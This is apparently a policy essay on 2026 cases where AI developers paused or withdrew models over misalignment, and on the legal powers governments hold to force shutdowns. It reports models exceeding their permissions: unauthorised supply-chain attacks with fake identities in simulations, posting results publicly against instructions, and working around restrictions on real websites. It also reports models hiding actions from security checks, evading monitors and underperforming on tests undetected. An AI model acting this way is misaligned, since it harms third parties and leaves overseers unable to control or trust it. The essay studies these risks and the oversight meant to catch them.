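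This is the clearest case so far of a company giving up a product because of misalignment. OpenAI gave the model's behaviour as its reason, and it acted on test results without waiting for customers to be harmed.

The cancellation of Astra 6.1 came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), the journalist Jasper Jackson expected people to call the cancellation a publicity stunt, since warnings about dangerous AI also advertise its power. He found this unconvincing, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

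Still, OpenAI was giving up only one version of a model, and it already had a replacement in GPT-6 Astra, which had been on the market for less than four weeks. It also planned to reuse the cancelled model's base model, the expensive general-purpose model that further training turns into a finished product. OpenAI published safety documents for GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the family, and on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra.

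Shlegeris predicted this response, and worried that it might remove the bad behaviour but not its cause. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, also said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests where a fault appeared does not necessarily remove the fault. He said OpenAI would need evidence that the improvement held beyond those tests. The GPT-6.2 system card has a section on "blocker deception", which suggests that OpenAI was at least testing the new model for dishonesty, though good results on its own tests would only partly address Barez's concern.

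### Models left in use

OpenAI had already offered evidence of this kind for GPT-6 Astra. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company built tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems when they could not solve a task. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, got a less reassuring result than OpenAI, whose tests found that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. Before the release, the institute gave Astra hacking tests in a completely simulated world, with the model's hacking safeguards switched off. Astra created fake identities and tried to slip malicious code into simulated open-source software, which nobody had authorised. It ran these supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of the simulations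 (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026), a higher rate than for Sol or GPT-5.5 (UK AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

Both results can be right. OpenAI modelled its test on the last incident and had been training Astra to respect restrictions, and the improvement may not have carried over to a different opportunity to break them. The model may also have often detected that it was in a simulation. Jackson quoted Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's work on this, as saying that the behaviour was still concerning because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets "it stated were real".

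On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When told to evade the company's monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. A critic argued in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* that some of the behaviour OpenAI counted as better alignment might be a warning sign. A model that has learned to hide its misbehaviour would also do well on many alignment tests.

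There is no sign that OpenAI withdrew GPT-6 Astra over the simulated attacks it attempted in testing. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* discussed them a day after the model's release, and UK AISI's fuller account appeared on the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, still distinguished the institute's tests from public deployment, where safeguards are on. The restrictions on the model date from its launch, when OpenAI initially limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and added monitoring that can stop a task if the model seems to be doing something unauthorised.

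OpenAI could reasonably argue that those safeguards made GPT-6 Astra acceptable to sell, since the institute had tested it without them. But the company could presumably have added the same safeguards to GPT-6.1 Astra. It may have found the newer model much worse, or been deterred by the higher cost of withdrawing a model.

Anthropic faced a similar question about Claude Mythos 5. On 28 July, UK AISI discovered that agents in one of its hacking tests had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to pressure the person in charge to accept it. That person refused, and the institute found no evidence of real harm.

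The institute ended every run within an hour of the alert and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards against hacking, and it stressed that nobody could buy Mythos 5 in that form. Anthropic does not appear to have withdrawn or restricted the model in response. At the end of August, the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was analysing the incident along with others from its own testing. In those, Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but an outside partner's mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts for similar cases and found none as severe beyond the four it already knew about.

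When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause. That position became harder to maintain on 9 October, when Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension restricts testing but does not affect customers or most of the company's own work.

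Eleven days later METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is a problem for any policy of stopping when the evidence gets bad enough, because a company with weak methods could miss the evidence and keep its models in use in good faith.

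### The model OpenAI took from its own staff

One episode is closer to Shlegeris's scenario than the rest, though it received less attention than the pauses. In the first half of 2026, some OpenAI staff were using a research model that was designed to work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models had given up. It posted some results on a public website after being told to share them only inside the company. In another task, it tried to get other systems' private answers and disguised what it was doing from a security check.

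OpenAI fully withdrew the model from internal use. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity, but one was an attempt to get into other employees' computing workspaces without a good reason, which some people would consider more serious. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it said it had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

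Stopping gave the researchers time to learn things they could not have learned while the model was in general use, as it did in the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*. OpenAI used what it learned to bring the model back, whereas the company in the story used it to justify retiring the model. OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the same day it concluded that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face.

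### How far these cases test Shlegeris's prediction

In 2026, OpenAI paused training twice, cancelled a finished model and withdrew another from its own researchers, while its closest rival carried on. This record counts against the most cynical view, that a company will explain away any inconvenient evidence. Misalignment was the main reason OpenAI cancelled the finished model and withdrew the research model. The September training pause was a response to both misalignment and a security failure, while the summer pause had mixed causes. The slowdown of Astra on 7 August was a response to capability.

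No company in these cases went long without a model it depended on. The research model had only limited use and later returned. GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor was on sale, and its successor came out within two months. The September pause came closest to such a loss, since OpenAI's researchers lost both their most advanced models and their training runs, but only for about a week. In Shlegeris's scenario, the company loses nearly all its research capacity and doesn't know when it will get it back.

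The misbehaviour was also milder than the kind he had in mind. Both OpenAI and the UK institute concluded that their agents were trying to complete their assigned tasks, using methods nobody had approved. Better training and stronger containment are a sensible response to that, but they would be a much worse response to a model secretly working against the company. We cannot tell from the 2026 cases whether OpenAI would notice the difference or act on it.

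Pausing or withdrawing models will probably become riskier. OpenAI expects its models to "soon drive most security work", including defending against other models, and it already relied on AI agents to check the defences it built in September. If a company in that position withdrew its best models, it would lose part of its protection against the models it suspected of misalignment.

Jackson thought OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but found it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. He argued that the company had repeatedly failed to contain its own models and had apparently taken weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Even if OpenAI kept behaving sensibly, he said, Google, Meta and other companies trying to catch up would have strong reasons not to. Barez also welcomed the decision and wanted independent oversight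 of such choices. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was less impressed, telling the Science Media Centre that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see", and called for enforceable government rules.

Companies know far more about their unreleased models than any government does. That can change if they give outsiders early access, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. A government institute tested the model before its release and found that it attacked more often than its predecessors, but the decision to release it remained OpenAI's.

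## What governments can order, and whether they would

In June 2026 the US government for the first time forced a company to take a frontier model out of use, and it needed only a single letter to do so. The episode shows that officials can act very quickly, but the model had not misbehaved, and the power they used would be poorly suited to a misaligned model.

### The order against Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a few trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for every customer to be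 sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which cites a copy seen by Bloomberg. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds he relied on. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

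The order addressed the danger that people would misuse a model that did what they asked, not misalignment. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026).

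The evidence was also thin. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision and said the law did not require them to.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the restrictions on Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was back in use the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.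 The law firm Spencer Fane pointed out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Lutnick's letter contained no criteria for reimposing them and no right to a hearing or an appeal.

The legal basis may not survive a serious challenge. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Fable 5's users receive answers to their questions but not the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects the best counterargument, which is that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers. The export rules exclude compiled software from the relevant restriction even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code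 from it.

Even if the courts upheld the order, it controlled who could use the model, not whether it ran. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for Americans too, but only because it could not check nationality at short notice. If a company caught a model scheming while doing the company's own research, an order of this kind would remove foreign staff from the project and let their American colleagues continue. The government could threaten more in private, and the company might well give in, but the government would be relying on the company's fear of further orders.

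### What the written laws allow

The European Union has a power better suited to the problem. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and can accept binding commitments instead. It can also require the provider to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act's preamble lists problems of control and of alignment with human intent among the sources of such risk, so the Commission could treat a model's scheming as a source of systemic risk in itself.

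Article 93 uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but not these powers.

The power has two large gaps. It covers only the European market, so an American company could withdraw a model there and keep it running everywhere else. The Act also mostly doesn't cover research and development before a model goes on the market, or models that a company uses purely for internal processes, like the one in Shlegeris's scenario.

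American states can demand information and impose fines, but their laws do not let officials stop a deployment because a model is dangerous. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. One type of reportable incident is close to scheming. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

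SB 53 also lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework, which gives some legal force to companies' promises. But a company can avoid the fine by promising little, or by revising the framework and publishing its reasons. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

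New York followed a similar course. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have prohibited deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition of amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

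An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Ten days later the government pulled Fable 5. When Lutnick restored it, he said in a post that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary arrangement. Its details were still confidential in September, when ARI (2026), an advocacy group, urged President Trump to publish them.

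Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, made a similar complaint, writing that the present arrangement offers nothing between "do nothing" and "a shutdown felt around the world".

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a bill to fill this gap on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to keep the technical ability to stop their models and cut off users' access, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could then order a proportionate response,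 up to a complete shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but a reconsideration request would not suspend the order.

Unlike the export rules, the bill deals directly with misalignment. The department could use the power if a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its intentions from a monitoring system or gained unauthorised access to its own weights, even if no one had been hurt. It could therefore act when a model is caught trying to escape, the case in which Shlegeris expects a company to find reasons to carry on.

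However, the bill excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it applies only to companies that offer the technology to outsiders. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The government might answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that a test is no longer controlled once it reaches another company's servers. But the unreleased model would still fall outside the bill. The bill's list of incidents also leaves out what happened in the Fable 5 case, where a researcher talked a model past its safeguards. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, says the bill addresses the problems behind both cases, but as drafted it might not have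 authorised a shutdown in either.

The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, from companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, read this to mean that every new model would start out exempt, although the first day of a release is the most dangerous. The department would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, so it could probably close this gap without a new law.

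The bill would fine companies up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. Over a full year, the larger fine would come to $7.3 billion, which would ruin a company near the bill's revenue threshold, but a leading developer could pay it. Anthropic said in April 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, so the maximum fine would have taken roughly a quarter of its revenue at that time, and would take less if its revenue has grown since. Paying might be cheaper for such a company than switching off its main product. The bill would also let the attorney general seek a court order, which is a stronger threat because executives who ignored it would risk being held in contempt.

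At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, and House Democrats, who will hold the majority from January, had just elected him chair of their caucus. A rival bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also create an emergency shutdown power, held by a new official in the Commerce Department. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as incident reporting. thezvi noted that nobody else could enforce the law if that official chose not to.

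### Models that anyone can copy

All of these powers depend on the developer controlling the model. Customers of Fable 5 sent their requests to computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners ran, so Anthropic could cut everyone off in an evening. An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download. Each copy runs on its owner's machines without contacting the developer, and the owner can copy it again or retrain it to remove its safeguards. Once thousands of people in many countries have the file, the developer cannot disable it and has no list of who has it.

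Governments could still make such a model harder to get and to use. They could order the developer to stop distributing it and tell sites such as Hugging Face to remove the download. They could also forbid cloud companies to run it, or businesses and public bodies to use it. Large models need expensive hardware, so these steps would end much ordinary commercial use. But someone with a private copy and enough chips, or a cloud company in a country that declined to cooperate, could still run the model with any misalignment it had.

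As written, the Kill Switch bill is strictest with hosted models, which are the easiest to withdraw, and largely leaves out open-weight models. A developer that only publishes weights does not offer the technology through a hosted service and is unlikely to earn $500 million from it. The bill separately exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use. A company that sold access to an open-weight model at a large enough scale could be covered, but it could shut down only its own service. When Homeland Security updates the definitions, it must consider how developers make weights available. thezvi expected supporters of open models to fear that a later rule would impose a duty that is impossible to meet.

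### Whether Washington would slow down

The Trump administration did not order any halt after the Hugging Face break-in, in which a model attacked other people's computers, even though it had used a doubtful legal power on weak evidence in June. In late July the president said he was considering controls but warned against falling behind China (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*). In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Trump answered the next day that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). After OpenAI disclosed more incidents later that month, he said the US would not be "putting on brakes" and again cited its lead.

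The two responses are more consistent than they look. The June order kept a powerful American model away from foreigners, as a government might do to protect a lead. Withdrawing a misaligned model would take it away from Americans too. If officials believe that the leading country will gain a decisive military and economic advantage, that a rival is months behind, and that the rival would not stop, then each month of delay seems more dangerous to them than a model that usually follows instructions. By this reasoning, a government might even press a company to keep using a model that its own safety staff wanted to withdraw.

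One reply to this argument is that withdrawing a model doesn't have to halt AI development. A government can order one model out of use, and the company can go back to an older one while it trains a replacement, as OpenAI did after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days, and nobody has shown that China gained from it. The reply is convincing for a single model with a good substitute, but less so if the fault comes from the training method and every recent model shares it, because the company would then have to return to a much older model or stop for months.

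Another reply is that a lead is worth little if the leader does not control its own models. A scheming model would threaten both China and the United States, whichever country had trained it, so each government would have a reason to stop its own dangerous models even if the other carried on. But officials have to believe in the danger first, and in September Trump said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen".

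Chinese officials may be more worried about AI than the argument assumes. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The same month China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards that cover a system's whole life. These statements weaken the claim that China would never slow down, but they don't show that it would, since American developers have expressed the same fears and kept racing.

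Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information on the dangers of AI. Before they met, Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted that fears of catastrophe had put the subject at the top of their agenda, while PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each side saw the other as the problem. Sharing information is a much smaller step than letting the other side check that a training run has stopped. It could still matter if evidence of misalignment emerged, because a government that heard of a serious incident from its rival would have less reason to suspect that talk of danger was a trick.

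### Pausing together

On 29 September, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, AI companies joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January 2027. None of these measures requires a company to halt a model or lets the government order it to. An auditor might find evidence the company had missed or played down, but the company would still decide how to respond.

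Companies that say they cannot stop alone could try to stop together, but competition law makes that risky. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. US law forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce, but each may reach the same decision independently, and public statements alone are fairly weak evidence of an agreement. A real joint pause would be easier to challenge in court, because the companies would have to agree on which models to stop and for how long, and show one another that they had done it.

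Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. If the government ordered a shutdown under a clear statute, companies would largely avoid the antitrust problem because they would be obeying the law rather than an agreement among themselves.
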